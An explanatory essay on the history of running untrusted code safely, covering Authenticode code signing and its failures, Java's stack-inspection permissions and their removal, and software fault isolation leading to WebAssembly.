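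Some of the publicity promised much more. In their launch announcement, Microsoft (1996) and the certificate authority VeriSign assured readers that the checks on developers removed any worry about impostors. A page promoting Internet Explorer 4.0 was titled *Use Authenticode to verify that the Web won't harm your computer*, although a signature cannot show that a program is harmless.

### Exploder

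Fred McLain, a programmer in the Seattle area, tested the accountability argument almost immediately. On 17 June 1996 he posted a control named Exploder. It waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 in the normal way, and switched off the power on computers that supported this.

The Exploder control was unsigned at first. In August, Gonzalez (1996) tried it with a test version of the browser, which warned that the control was unsigned and might contain viruses. Days later, Woods (1996) tried it with the release version. The browser showed a message titled "Potential security violation avoided", Woods clicked "OK", and Exploder shut down the machine anyway. This is one user's report, and it suggests a bug in the browser more than a flaw in the idea of signing.

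By 23 August McLain had signed Exploder with a $20 individual publisher's certificate from VeriSign. Authenticode now worked as Microsoft had designed it to and correctly identified the author, but the control still turned off the computer.

Microsoft and VeriSign complained that McLain had broken the publisher's pledge, and said that Exploder was an actual denial-of-service attack. After several weeks of argument, VeriSign revoked his certificate. According to O'Reilly, VeriSign had never before revoked a certificate without the holder's permission. Internet Explorer 3.0 could not look up revoked certificates, so its users could still run Exploder. Version 3.0.1 could, and if the user had turned on checking, it reported that the control was invalid.

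Supporters of ActiveX considered this a success because a named person had signed a hostile control and lost his certificate. But McLain had published his warning under his own name, and his control did something no victim could miss. An attacker who wanted to steal files would have avoided both. Exploder was a very easy test of accountability, and most of the response still came too late for anyone using version 3.0.

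### The Quicken demonstration

A television broadcast on 28 January 1997 showed the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, demonstrating a quieter attack. Debora Weber-Wulff, a lecturer in Berlin, described it in a message that Atluru (1997) forwarded to a security mailing list. When the victim visits a web page, a control starts automatically and looks for Quicken, a program for managing household finances. If it finds Quicken, it adds a transfer to the list of payments waiting to go to the bank. The next time the victim sends the list with a valid PIN and one-time transaction number, the bank also pays the attacker, who never needs either number.

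Brad Silverberg, a Microsoft senior vice president, wrote in an open letter reprinted in RISKS Digest that the control was unsigned and that Internet Explorer's default setting would have blocked it. Fred Cohen, known for his early work on computer viruses, did not dispute this in his point-by-point reply, which also appeared in the Chaos Computer Club's *Die Datenschleuder* (1997). Authenticode therefore did not fail in the demonstration.

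The club did show how much a control could do once a user had let it in. Cohen argued that getting it in would not be difficult. An attacker could obtain a certificate without proving they were legitimate, or steal someone else's key. A user might also lower the security setting for one page and forget to raise it again.

### The argument in RISKS

Silverberg's letter and the news coverage set off a long debate in RISKS Digest. Bob Atkinson joined it in early March. *Microsoft Authenticode key security* (1997) records that he introduced himself as Authenticode's architect and main programmer and called his view "clearly very biased". The replies in RISKS Digest (1997) quote much of his defence. He wrote that suppliers and customers had decades if not centuries of experience with this model of conduct, and that it worked well. He argued that signing code meant taking explicit legal responsibility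 for it, and that criminals who signed a malicious control would leave "clear, unsmudged fingerprints" on it.

Jerry Leichter replied that the record of a control's signature was kept on the machine under attack. Windows 95 had no internal protection, so the control could erase that record within milliseconds. Leichter accepted that Windows NT could keep secure logs, but most people did not use it. Even a surviving log might not help, because a malicious control can wait for weeks before doing damage, or alter another program to do it.

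In RISKS Digest (1997), Peter Gutmann compared Authenticode to an office building where the guards check visitors' identity at the entrance and then let them go anywhere. After an explosion destroys the building and the evidence inside, investigators have either a visitors' book listing nearly 3,000 people or, if the book burned too, no suspects.

The comparison with shops also had problems. Leichter and Fergus Henderson pointed out that selling boxed software takes money and leaves records at every stage, which discourages fraud. The Internet removed those barriers for criminals as well as for honest publishers. Henderson added that a sensible criminal would sign with a stolen key. Microsoft kept its own keys in self-destructing boxes in a steel and concrete bunker, according to a passage from Atkinson in a reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, but a thief could steal a key from any careless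 publisher instead.

Li Gong, Java's security architect, doubted that the law would help much, since software companies had never accepted serious liability for their products. He also asked Atkinson how to set up Windows 95 so that a control could read and write files in only one directory, a restriction ActiveX had no way to impose.

The most damaging objection is that attackers can exploit a signed control even if its signer is honest. David Hopwood, who had broken the Java sandbox a year earlier, argued that ActiveX made every signed control worth attacking. A web page can call a control that somebody else wrote and signed, and pass it any data the page's author chooses. If the control has an exploitable bug, the attacker's instructions run under an honest company's signature, and any investigation leads to that company. Kevin McCurley had already set up a page that called a control from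 Microsoft's site. First-time visitors saw Microsoft's certificate, and on later visits the control ran without any warning.

*A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security* (Hopwood, 1997) described an ActiveX control that was dangerous even though it had no bug. A small independent company made the control, IntraApp, for use on companies' internal networks. IntraApp displayed a list of programs from a configuration file and ran whichever one the user selected. Any web page could tell IntraApp which file to use, so an attacker could show a harmless icon with a "Run" button that started a program of the attacker's choice. IntraApp's developer had honestly signed it and marked it as safe for pages to configure, and Microsoft had offered a demonstration version in its gallery of controls for several months.

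Such a control was almost impossible to withdraw. Its publisher could release a corrected version, but an attacker could still serve the old one, with its valid signature, to anyone who did not have the new one.

Leichter's objection about evidence is weaker when a system keeps its logs where a control can't reach them. O'Reilly describes one such arrangement, in which a company's web proxy records every control its employees download. Better logs don't address Hopwood's objection, because the signature still identifies the wrong party. To judge a signed control properly, Alice would need to know how well its publisher writes secure code, and the certificate contains no information about that.

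### Certificates in Microsoft's name

On 29 and 30 January 2001, VeriSign issued two code-signing certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who had falsely claimed to work for Microsoft. They were Class 3 certificates, the more expensive type for companies, which had cost $400 in 1996. VeriSign told Microsoft in mid-March, and Microsoft's *Erroneous VeriSign-Issued Digital Certificates Pose Spoofing Hazard* (2001) warned customers on 22 March.

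Windows did not automatically trust the false certificates, because users' earlier decisions to trust Microsoft applied to particular certificates and not to the company's name. The first time a user tried to run a program signed with either one, a warning would appear showing Microsoft as the signer. Microsoft acknowledged that even a security-conscious user might agree to run the program. To spot the fraud, a user had to open the certificate and check its date, since Microsoft had no genuine certificates from those two days.

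VeriSign revoked the certificates, but browsers could not detect this. A certificate should contain the address of the authority's revocation list, but VeriSign's code-signing certificates did not. The browser check introduced after Exploder had evidently not solved the problem. Microsoft had to write an update that stored a revocation list on each computer, consulted it when a certificate lacked the address, and turned on revocation checking for software publishers' certificates. It produced the update for every version of Windows since 1995, including those it no longer normally supported.

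Microsoft's Steve Lipner said at the time that there was no evidence that anyone had used the certificates, according to Information Security News. The incident matters because the authority had confirmed a false identity and the mechanism for correcting such mistakes also failed.

### "Click yes to continue"

By 2005 companies were using valid certificates to install unwanted software on a large scale. *How VeriSign Could Stop Drive-By Downloads* (Edelman, 2005) collected examples of pop-ups that offered to install a signed control while people browsed unrelated sites. Many of these programs tracked users or showed them advertisements, and some ran up charges by dialling expensive telephone numbers.

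VeriSign had issued one of the certificates to a company supposedly named "click yes to continue". The browser displayed the publisher's name in its installation prompt, so the name read as an instruction. The product name in another installer was "virus free". A third installer appeared repeatedly between messages falsely stating that users had to click "Yes" to view the site.

These certificates broke VeriSign's rules, which required accurate names and banned harmful software, and VeriSign's contracts allowed it to revoke them. Edelman argued that the company could find the worst cases by reading its customer list. A VeriSign scientist told him the day after publication that the company had disabled the "click yes to continue" certificate. Edelman estimated that hundreds or perhaps thousands of others still broke the rules. VeriSign had no form for reporting misuse of code-signing certificates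 at the time, although people had been asking for a complaints procedure since at least January 2000. It had one by March 2006.

Edelman thought that distributors could not easily keep replacing revoked certificates, which cost $200 to $600 each. Revocation could have made signing a real deterrent, but the company in charge of revoking certificates also earned money from every one it sold.

### Signed malware, stolen keys and a signed update

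Later measurements support Edelman's diagnosis. In *Certified PUP* (2015), Kotzias and colleagues analysed 356,000 samples of malicious and unwanted Windows programs. Between 88% and 95% of the signed samples were potentially unwanted programs, such as adware, while outright malware was seldom signed. Certificate authorities had revoked only 15% of the certificates behind the unwanted programs and 17% of those behind the malware.

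Kim and colleagues looked for malware that abused the identity of legitimate companies. Their *Certified Malware* (2017) reports 189 samples with valid signatures, made with 111 certificates, of which the certificate authorities had revoked 27. They also copied signatures from legitimate programs onto unsigned malware. A copied signature is invalid because the hash in it doesn't match the malware's, but some antivirus products stopped detecting the malware anyway. These products apparently treated the presence of a signature as evidence that a program was safe.

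Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, became public in 2010. It installed drivers, programs that run with the highest privileges in Windows, which carried a valid signature from Realtek, a Taiwanese hardware manufacturer. Researchers soon found a related driver signed as JMicron, another Taiwanese company. The attackers had almost certainly stolen both companies' private keys, as Henderson had predicted in 1997. VeriSign revoked the certificates, but the worm had already been spreading for months.

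In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, the attackers got their code signed without stealing a key. They broke into the company's build system, which turns source code into finished programs, and inserted a back door into Orion, its network-management product. SolarWinds then signed the result and distributed it as a normal update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, including several US government departments. The signature correctly showed that SolarWinds had signed the file and that nobody had changed it afterwards, but the attackers had inserted the back door before SolarWinds computed the hash.

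The rules for certificates have become stricter. Since June 2023, the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and software makers agree on common standards, has required publishers to keep their private keys in certified hardware from which the keys can't be copied. Certificates issued since 1 March 2026 may last no more than 460 days, down from 39 months. These rules address key theft, so they would make an attack like Stuxnet's harder, although an intruder who controls a publisher's computer may still be able to send files to the hardware for signing. They would not have stopped the SolarWinds update, which the company signed as usual.

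### Who reads the dialog?

In most of these cases, the attack still needed someone to agree to run the program. After checking a program, Authenticode showed a dialog box that named the signer and asked whether to run it, so the user decided whether to trust it. According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX Security*, the box also offered to accept all future controls from the same signer.

Atkinson considered this one of Authenticode's most important innovations, because it helped users understand and manage trust. Mary Ellen Zurko, a specialist in usable security, replied in RISKS Digest that logical explanations don't make software usable, and asked what user testing Microsoft had done. McGraw and Felten predicted more bluntly, in *Securing Java*'s "How Does Java Security Stack Up?", that people who have to choose between security and dancing pigs will choose the pigs every time.

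Good evidence on this came much later, from Android phones. Before installing an app, Android used to list the permissions it requested, such as access to the user's contacts, and the user could accept them all or cancel. To study these screens, Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online for *Android Permissions* (2012), and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory as they installed apps.

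In both groups, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory group, 42% did not know that the permission screens existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed an app to do. A minority noticed the warnings and understood them reasonably well, and the researchers suggested that these users might protect others by writing critical reviews.

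The study tested lists of permissions, so its numbers do not apply directly to a box that shows a publisher's name. A name is easier to read, but few users know enough to judge it, and the "click yes to continue" certificate misled people who did read the box. Felt and colleagues' results also give reason to doubt that more detailed prompts would lead to better decisions.

### The decision moves to the platform

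Companies could already make the decision for their employees, using a Microsoft tool that let an administrator install a list of approved certificates and block all others. In 2004 an update to Windows XP began blocking many of the pop-ups that Edelman had complained about.

Apple went much further. When its App Store opened in 2008, an ordinary iPhone would run only programs that Apple had approved. Developers had to identify themselves and sign their apps, as with Authenticode, but also submit them for review. Apple could reject an app or remove it from the store later. Approval by the store is an endorsement in Felten's sense, from a party that has at least examined the program. Google disclosed in 2012 that it was automatically scanning apps in its Android store, and it had added human reviewers by 2015. That year's version of Android also replaced the list of permissions shown at installation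 with individual requests, which appear when an app tries to use something sensitive.

Review also has limits, because it happens before the program reaches users. In *Jekyll on iOS* (2013), Wang and colleagues submitted an app with deliberate flaws that looked like ordinary bugs. After Apple approved it, they exploited the flaws remotely to make the app rearrange its own signed code into malicious behaviour that no reviewer had seen. In 2015 Chinese developers unknowingly built apps with XcodeGhost, a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools. As with SolarWinds, the developers signed the apps without knowing they contained malicious code. Many of these apps passed Apple's review.

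Stores also let one company decide what hundreds of millions of people may run, and the company can use that power for commercial reasons as well as for security. Android has always let users install apps from outside Google's store, at their own risk. In August 2025 Google announced that it would require the developers of those apps to verify their identity too, beginning with four countries in September 2026. It compared the requirement to an airport identity check, which is separate from bag screening.

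## Why did Java adopt fine-grained permissions and later abandon them?

A valid signature identifies who endorsed a program. In JDK 1.1, the 1997 release of Sun's Java Development Kit, a browser kept unsigned applets in the sandbox and gave any applet signed with a trusted key the same full access as software on the local disk. *An Introduction to Java 2 Security*, in *Securing Java*, compares this black-and-white choice with ActiveX, although Java at least confined unsigned code.

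Java could run an applet either inside the sandbox or outside it, and neither level suited a calendar applet that needed to save appointments in one directory. The applet could save nothing inside the sandbox, but if it ran outside, it could also read all of the user's mail. In December 1998 Sun replaced the two levels with a system of specific permissions, which Java kept for 26 years.

### Permissions in JDK 1.2

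From JDK 1.2 on, Java could apply a security policy to all code, including programs already on the machine. *Implementing Protection Domains in the Java Development Kit 1.2* (Gong and Schemers, 1998) describes the policy as a mapping from a piece of code's origin (a web address or local directory) and the keys that signed it to a set of permissions. A permission usually combines a target, such as a directory, with actions, such as reading and writing.

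For example, Alice's administrator could write an entry for Birch Software's calendar. The entry would apply only to code that comes from Birch's website and carries Birch's signature, and it would let that code read and write files under /home/alice/calendar and connect to Birch's servers. An applet that matches several entries gets the permissions from all of them, so code signed by two companies gets whatever the policy grants to either.

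When the calendar tries to read a file, Java checks whether any permission the calendar holds implies the requested one. Permission to read a whole directory implies permission to read each file in it. Java uses the check defined by the permission object stored with the policy, because the calling program may have supplied the object for the requested permission and could have written it to approve the request.

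The access check now depended on which program made the request, unlike in the older protection model. But someone still had to write the policy, and Java needed a reliable way to identify the requesting program.

### Three ways to enforce a policy

The second problem was hard because applets, libraries and the browser's own Java code shared memory and constantly called one another. *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, 1997) compared three solutions. All three use signatures to identify who is responsible for a program and then look up a policy. They differ in how they place a check between the program and the resources it tries to use.

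The first uses capabilities, which are unforgeable references that name a resource and grant the right to use it. An applet allowed to use one directory receives an object that opens files there, and it has no other way to open a file. Java suits this design because type safety stops a program from forging a reference.

Netscape and Microsoft took the second approach, extended stack introspection, in version 4.0 of their browsers. The security manager already looked for downloaded classes in the chain of calls behind a request, and the new browsers also considered who had signed each class.

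The Princeton team built the third, name-space management, as an add-on to Internet Explorer 3.0. Their class loader controlled which class each name referred to in an applet. It could hide Java's File class, or substitute a compatible class that silently added a directory such as /tmp/alice to the front of every path.

The team judged the three designs by ten criteria. Seven came from a classic 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, and the other three were practical. The designs differed on eight of them:

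| Criterion | Capabilities | Stack introspection | Name-space management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Simple, until one adds control over who may pass them on | Complex changes to the virtual machine | Possibly the simplest, but a bug in it could open the whole system |
| Denial by default | Very good | Good, except in Microsoft's version | Good |
| A check on every access | Weak, because programs can share capabilities unseen | Excellent | Potentially good, but Java's libraries leave gaps |
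| Least privilege | Very good, since a program can drop rights or pass on a few | Fairly good, since a privilege ends with the method that enabled it | Poor, since nobody can revoke a right after linking |
| Accountability | The log may name the wrong program | The log can show who enabled each privilege | Little information while the program runs |
| Speed | No added cost | Slowest | No added cost |
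| Compatibility | Needs new Java libraries | Old applets still work | Old applets still work |
| Calls between machines | Extend naturally, but leaks get worse | Could help show on whose behalf a request runs | Comparable to a directory service |

The designs were equal on the other two criteria. In all of them, programs could corrupt the data they shared with each other, and every design could show the user the same dialog boxes.

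Wallach and colleagues favoured a hybrid. They found the complexity of stack introspection "troubling", but capabilities would have required programmers to give up Java's standard libraries. Reflection, added in JDK 1.1 to let a running program inspect classes and call their methods, could defeat the team's own name-space system. Sun chose stack introspection, now usually called stack inspection. According to Gong and Schemers, Sun's engineers added it without changing the virtual machine or breaking existing programs.

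### The stack-inspection rule

While a Java program runs, the virtual machine keeps a stack with one entry, called a frame, for each method that has started and not yet finished. The newest frame is on top, and below it is the method that called it. When a library method is about to do something dangerous, Java examines the stack as follows:

1. Start with the newest frame.
2. If the code in this frame lacks the permission, refuse.
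3. If this frame has asserted privilege, allow the operation.
4. Otherwise, move to the caller's frame and return to step 2. If there are no more callers, allow the operation.

Access therefore succeeds only if every caller, back to and including the nearest frame that asserted privilege, holds the permission. Number the frames from 1 (the oldest) to n (the newest), and let Pᵢ be the permissions of the code in frame i. Let k be the newest frame that asserted privilege, or 1 if there is none. Then

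allow(p) if and only if Pᵢ implies p for every i from k to n.

A thread is a part of a program that runs alongside the rest. Each new thread inherits the stack of the thread that started it, so an applet can't escape the rule by starting a new thread.

Suppose Birch's calendar asks a trusted font library to draw a heading in Garamond. The library has to read the font from disk, so it calls Java's file-reading class, which triggers the check. The stack then looks like this, newest frame first:

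| Frame | Whose code | May it read the font file? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the file | Java's own library | Yes |
| Load the font | Font library | Yes |
| Draw the heading | Birch's calendar | No |

Without a privileged block, Java's access check fails at the third frame because the calendar does not have permission to read fonts. The heading does not appear, although nobody intended to block it.

The font library's programmer can fix this by putting the file-reading code in a privileged block with the doPrivileged method. Java then stops checking at the second frame and allows the read. The calendar gets its heading but still cannot open the font file itself. The privilege ends when the block does. In test versions of JDK 1.2, programmers had to end it with a separate call, which they could forget.

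A privileged block doesn't help an applet that the library calls back. If the font library called a method of the calendar from inside the block, the calendar's frame would be newer than the library's, so Java would check it first and refuse access. Wallach and colleagues call an attempt to exploit such calls a luring attack.

Privileged blocks have a serious weakness. *Beyond Stack Inspection* (Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, 2007) describes a trusted class that opens its log file in a privileged block and takes the file's name from a public variable. A program with no permissions can set that variable to the name of the password file and ask the class to start logging, which overwrites the passwords. The class is a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its authority for someone who lacks it.

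The rule also depends on Java identifying each caller correctly, which it failed to do with the hostile applet of August 2012.

### Influence from code that has returned

When a method finishes, its frame disappears, so any later check does not cover it. Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, describe a trusted program that gets the name of a temporary file from an untrusted plug-in and then deletes that file. The plug-in returns the name of the password file instead. The plug-in has no right to delete anything, but its frame is gone by the time of the check, so the deletion succeeds.

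One could say that the trusted program should have checked the name. Abadi and Fournet reply that the appeal of stack inspection was that it protected code whose authors had never thought about security. They propose keeping a record of current rights, R, and reducing it whenever a piece of code with permissions S runs:

R ← R ∩ S

R, the program's current set of rights, stays reduced after the plug-in returns. The program has lost the right to delete files, so the deletion fails. A programmer who has checked the plug-in's answer can restore the lost rights explicitly. Java would also no longer have to walk the stack at each check. The paper had no detailed measurements of speed because the design had not been fully built into a working runtime.

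History-based control can also block harmless requests. In an example from Pistoia and colleagues, a program calls an untrusted component that only prints "The program has started", then opens a file whose name the program itself chose. History-based control blocks the file access, but would allow it if the program opened the file before calling the component. Pistoia and colleagues proposed tracking which code influenced the values used in an operation, but had built only part of their system.

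Researchers found the underlying problem in Eclipse, a widely used programming tool. A component without permission to read a system setting could influence which setting a trusted component read. Java continued to use stack inspection despite this problem.

### OpenJDK's reasons for giving up

OpenJDK, the project that develops the standard version of Java, proposed phasing out the whole permission system, by then known as the Security Manager, in *JEP 411* (2021). This formal proposal to change Java gives several reasons besides the end of applets.

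The most concrete reason for abandoning them was the work of maintaining them. Java 1.0 had eight core packages, so it was feasible to put checks in all the right places. As the libraries grew, Java acquired dozens of permissions and hundreds of checks. OpenJDK's *JEP 486*, a later proposal, counted more than 1,000 methods that had to check permissions and more than 1,200 that had to assert their own. For example, when a program asks for the local time, Java reads its time-zone file, so the time library needs a privileged block for the same reason as the font library. Developers had to review every change to these methods with the permission system in mind, even though very few users turned it on.

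Policies were also brittle. A developer might only want to stop a program from reading files outside one directory, but could not write a policy that allowed everything except that. Once the Security Manager was on, it refused everything the policy did not list, so the developer also had to find and grant every other permission the program used.

A program could need permissions for operations that only its libraries performed. If a library opened a network connection and its author had not used a privileged block, the calling program needed permission to open that connection too. Many developers avoided this problem by granting a permission called AllPermission, which removed the protection.

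Checks also slowed programs down. On a 1997 workstation, Gong and Schemers measured about 175 microseconds for a check with four groups of code on the stack and 334 with 22, which they considered efficient. OpenJDK describes the slowdown as often unacceptable, and Java always left the Security Manager off by default for programs started from the command line.

OpenJDK says few projects used the Security Manager. It names the search engine Elasticsearch, which shipped with a policy restricting itself, and the web server Tomcat. The programming tool NetBeans used a custom Security Manager mainly to stop plug-ins from shutting down the whole program and to observe what they did. OpenJDK cites no survey of adoption, but its developers were likely to know which users complained when something broke.

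Finally, the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software issues on a 2020 industry list. Many modern attacks use malicious data, such as an XML document that makes a legitimate program connect to an attacker's server. The figure is weak evidence against the Security Manager, because Sun built it to confine code, not to correct how programs handle input. But the figure helps explain why the maintainers wanted to spend their time elsewhere.

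### Removal, and the people who objected

Java 17 began warning users in 2021 that the Security Manager would be removed. OpenJDK later reported that there was hardly any discussion of the warnings, and that Tomcat and several other projects had dropped their support. Their decision to drop support is poor evidence that nobody needed the feature, because a project has little choice once Java announces its removal. *KIP-1006*, a plan from the Apache Kafka data-streaming project, presents dropping support as preparation for the removal, so that users could upgrade to a Java version without the Security Manager.

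Some developers objected. In September 2024 Lothar Kimmeringer wrote to an OpenJDK mailing list that he had found no replacement for the check that stops code from shutting down the program. The only suggestion he had found for replacing the check on starting other programs was to use features of the operating system. That would tie his application to particular operating systems, which he had written it in Java 20 years earlier to avoid. Bateman (2024), in *New candidate JEP*, replied for Oracle that Kimmeringer could use an agent, a Java program that rewrites other code as it loads.

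Loïc Mathieu asked for something closer to a sandbox. In a message quoted in *JEP proposed to target JDK 24* (Buckley, 2024), he sketched a block of code in which a plug-in could not start threads or other programs, shut down Java, or open files outside its working directory.

OpenJDK had already tried several mechanisms for intercepting such calls and rejected them, because the uses were too varied and the maintenance would never end. It also warned that malicious code has countless ways around interception. An agent can therefore stop a careless plug-in from shutting down the program, but it can't replace a sandbox. For sandboxing, OpenJDK recommends tools outside Java, such as containers, which limit what a whole program can reach.

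JDK 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager in March 2025, and Java now won't start if a user tries to turn it on. That removed the last reason to keep the applet code, since neither browsers nor recent versions of Java could run applets (OpenJDK, *JEP 504*, 2024). JDK 26 removed the code in March 2026 (InfoQ, 2026). Inside Java's *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (2025) describes the removal as a ten-year project. Updates to JDK 8 still support applets for the few organisations that need them.

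### Unworkable, or in the wrong place?

One could conclude from this history that fine-grained permissions do not work, because hardly anyone will write a detailed policy and those who try give up and grant everything. In OpenJDK's experience, few applications enabled the Security Manager, and most of those granted all permissions to their code. Microsoft's .NET also dropped its own version of stack inspection.

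The other reading is that the permissions failed because of where Java enforced them and because developers had to work them out by hand. The tools OpenJDK now recommends also restrict access to files and network connections, and OpenJDK describes them as widely used and fairly easy to learn, so restricting a program to particular resources is evidently workable. But these tools apply one set of limits to a whole program, while Java tried to set separate limits for each library inside it.

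The complaint about missing tools is only partly right. *From Stack Inspection to Access Control* (Besson, Blanc and colleagues, 2004) presented a program that searched large .NET libraries for security defects of this kind. The Eclipse developers used another program to work out which permissions each component needed and where to put privileged blocks. OpenJDK still listed the lack of tools as an obstacle in 2021, so these tools had evidently not reached ordinary developers.

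Better tools would have helped most with software that its users already trusted, because a tool can infer what a program does but not what it should do. If a stranger's calendar program copies Alice's address book to a server, the tool will list access to the address book as a permission the program needs.

The evidence fits the second reading better, at least for limits on whole programs. Nobody has shown that developers would maintain separate permissions for every library, even with good tools.

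Java's designers had a practical reason, speed, for keeping everything in one runtime. Wallach and colleagues found that a call between two software components on a Windows PC took 0.2 microseconds when they shared memory and 230 when hardware protection separated them. Java programs crossed between more and less trusted code about 30,000 times per second of processor time, so the team estimated that hardware protection would make them seven to nine times slower. The estimate assumed that programs would keep crossing as often, but the team acknowledged that designers of systems with hardware protection bundle calls together to cross less, which takes some extra development time.

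## How can machine code from a stranger be made safe to run?

Java could confine a program only because the program arrived as bytecode, which a verifier could check for type errors. ActiveX accepted ordinary machine code, which runs faster and can come from any programming language, but had no way to confine it. In the 1990s researchers worked out three ways to run a stranger's machine code under limits. A tool can rewrite the code so it cannot reach memory outside its own region. The host can filter the code's requests to the operating system, or the producer can supply a proof that the code obeys the host's rules.

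### Rewriting the code

An operating system normally gives each program its own process, with separate memory, but calls between processes are slow. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) proposed running untrusted code in the host program's process and adding instructions to confine it. One example in the paper was Quark XPress, a desktop publishing program that people extended with modules from other companies. Bugs in the modules could corrupt the program's data, and users blamed Quark.

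Software-based fault isolation gives the untrusted code two segments of memory, one for its instructions and one for its data. All the addresses in a segment begin with the same bits. Tan (2017), in *Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation*, states the policy exactly. Let the data segment run from DB to DL and the code segment from CB to CL, and let SE be a set of outside addresses where the host's services begin. Then:

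- every address the code reads or writes must lie in [DB, DL];
- every address it jumps to must lie in [CB, CL] or belong to SE.

The code also cannot change its own instructions after the host has checked them, because the policy bars it from writing to the code segment.

A tool can check many instructions before the program runs, such as a jump to a fixed address. Instructions that take their address from a register, a small store inside the processor, are harder to check because the register's value depends on what the program has done so far. Comparing each of these addresses with both limits of the segment would work but be slow. Wahbe and colleagues instead force each address into the right segment.

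Suppose the data segment consists of the 16 megabytes whose addresses begin with the hexadecimal digits 20, and the program tries to write to 0x35001234, which belongs to the host. The tool has inserted two instructions before the write:

| Step | Operation | Address |
|---|---|---|
| The program supplies an address | | 0x35001234 |
| Clear the segment bits | AND with 0x00FFFFFF | 0x00001234 |
| Insert the program's own segment | OR with 0x20000000 | 0x20001234 |

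The write goes to 0x20001234, in the program's own data. An address already in the segment doesn't change, so a correct program behaves as before. A faulty program gets no error message and may corrupt its own data, but the host's memory stays intact. Wahbe and colleagues also describe a four-instruction version for debugging, which stops the program at the bad address.

A malicious program might try to skip the two instructions by jumping straight to the write. To guard against this, the tool reserves five registers that only the inserted instructions may change. Two of them hold the forced addresses, one for data and one for code, and the others hold the mask and the two segment numbers. Every risky write takes its address from the reserved data register. That register always holds an address inside the segment, so skipping the two instructions doesn't let the program write outside it.

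The host does not have to trust the tool that rewrote the code, because a small verifier checks the code when the host loads it. The verifier finds each instruction that changes a reserved address register and follows the next few instructions. It rejects the code if the program could use the register, or jump elsewhere, before the register holds a valid address again.

Code confined to its own segment of memory could still do harm by calling the operating system, for example to delete a file. Wahbe and colleagues therefore replaced direct calls to the operating system with calls to a trusted module, which checks whether each request is safe. The code can leave its segment only through a table of approved entry points that it cannot alter.

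On two kinds of DEC workstation, the rewritten programs took on average about 4% longer to run. A call into isolated code took 1.1 microseconds on the slower machine, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary procedure call and 205 for a round trip between two processes. The group also tested POSTGRES, a database that lets users add their own functions. In a query that crossed the boundary 1.4 million times, fault isolation added 5.7% to the running time, and the group estimated that separate processes would have added 32%.

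The 4% figure covers only writes and jumps. Guarding reads as well raised the average overhead to 22% on one machine and 18% on the other, so most later systems left reads unguarded and enforced only part of the policy that Tan states. Code confined this way cannot damage the host's data, but it can read everything in the process, including any passwords.

Wahbe and colleagues had intended their technique for extensions to databases and operating systems, but two of them soon applied it to the Web. *Omniware*, by Lucco, Sharp and Wahbe, describes a browser plug-in that ran programs written in C and C++. The programs were sent as instructions for an imaginary processor, and the plug-in translated them into real machine code with the checks included. Eight test programs ran 5.8% slower on average than ordinary compiled code. Omniware offered much of what Java did, at close to full speed and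 without a new language to learn, but Java was already in the leading browser.

### From PC processors to WebAssembly

The original technique did not work on the x86 processors in most personal computers. Every instruction on the DEC machines was four bytes long, but x86 instructions vary in length and can start at any byte, so jumping into the middle of one makes the processor read a different instruction. For example, the five bytes B8 CD 80 00 00 load the number 32,973 into a register. A program that jumps to the second byte instead runs CD 80, which is a request to the Linux operating system. A verifier that reads the code from the top would miss that request.

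In 2006, McCamant and Morrisett's *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* solved this by dividing the code into 16-byte chunks. Their tool adds padding so that no instruction crosses a chunk boundary, and forces every computed jump to land at the start of a chunk. It puts each risky write in the same chunk as the instruction that corrects its address, so a jump cannot skip the correction and land on the write. The tool therefore doesn't need the kind of reserved registers that the original method used.

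They also reduced the two inserted instructions to one by choosing the segments carefully. With the data segment at 0x20000000, an AND with 0x20FFFFFF turns 0x35001234 into 0x20001234. Some other addresses, such as 0x15001234, become 0x00001234. The tool leaves that low region of memory unused, so a write there does no harm.

The padding made programs run 21% slower on average and increased their file sizes by between 62% and 96%, but the security argument was much stronger than before. Two earlier x86 tools had relied on the compiler to keep the stack in its place, and McCamant and Morrisett show a short C function that defeats both by moving the stack to wherever the attacker wants to write. Their own system relies on a verifier, which is about 500 lines long in one version, and an existing instruction decoder. They also wrote a machine-checked proof that any program the verification method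 accepts stays within its limits.

Google took up the idea in Native Client, which let web pages run machine code in the Chrome browser. Native Client used bundles of 16 or 32 bytes, much like these chunks, and a verifier rejected any module that contained a forbidden instruction. In *Adapting Software Fault Isolation to Contemporary CPU Architectures* (2010), Sehr, Muth and colleagues reported average slowdowns of under 5% on ARM processors and 7% on 64-bit PCs. Much of the improvement came from choosing instructions better and padding less. These versions did not restrict reads either, but Google ran each module in a separate process from the browser, so the browser's cookies were not in the memory the module could read.

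Native Client worked well technically, but only Chrome ever supported it. In 2017 Google announced that it would replace Native Client on web pages with WebAssembly, which Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple had also adopted. Like Omniware's programs, a WebAssembly module consists of instructions for an imaginary processor. Compilers can produce these modules from C, C++, Rust and many other languages. The browser validates the module and then translates it into machine code.

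A module keeps its data in one block of memory and refers to it by position, counting from zero. It has no instruction for jumping to an arbitrary address. When it calls a function through a computed number, the browser looks the number up in a table and checks that the function has the expected type. A module also cannot call the operating system, and can use only the functions the host gives it when it starts.

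On a 64-bit computer, confining a module to its own memory slows it very little. A classic module uses 32-bit memory addresses, so the browser can set aside more address space than any instruction in the module could reach. An access beyond the module's real memory hits an unused page, and the hardware stops it. This works for reads as well as writes, so confining reads, which slowed programs the most in the 1993 design, now adds almost no running time.

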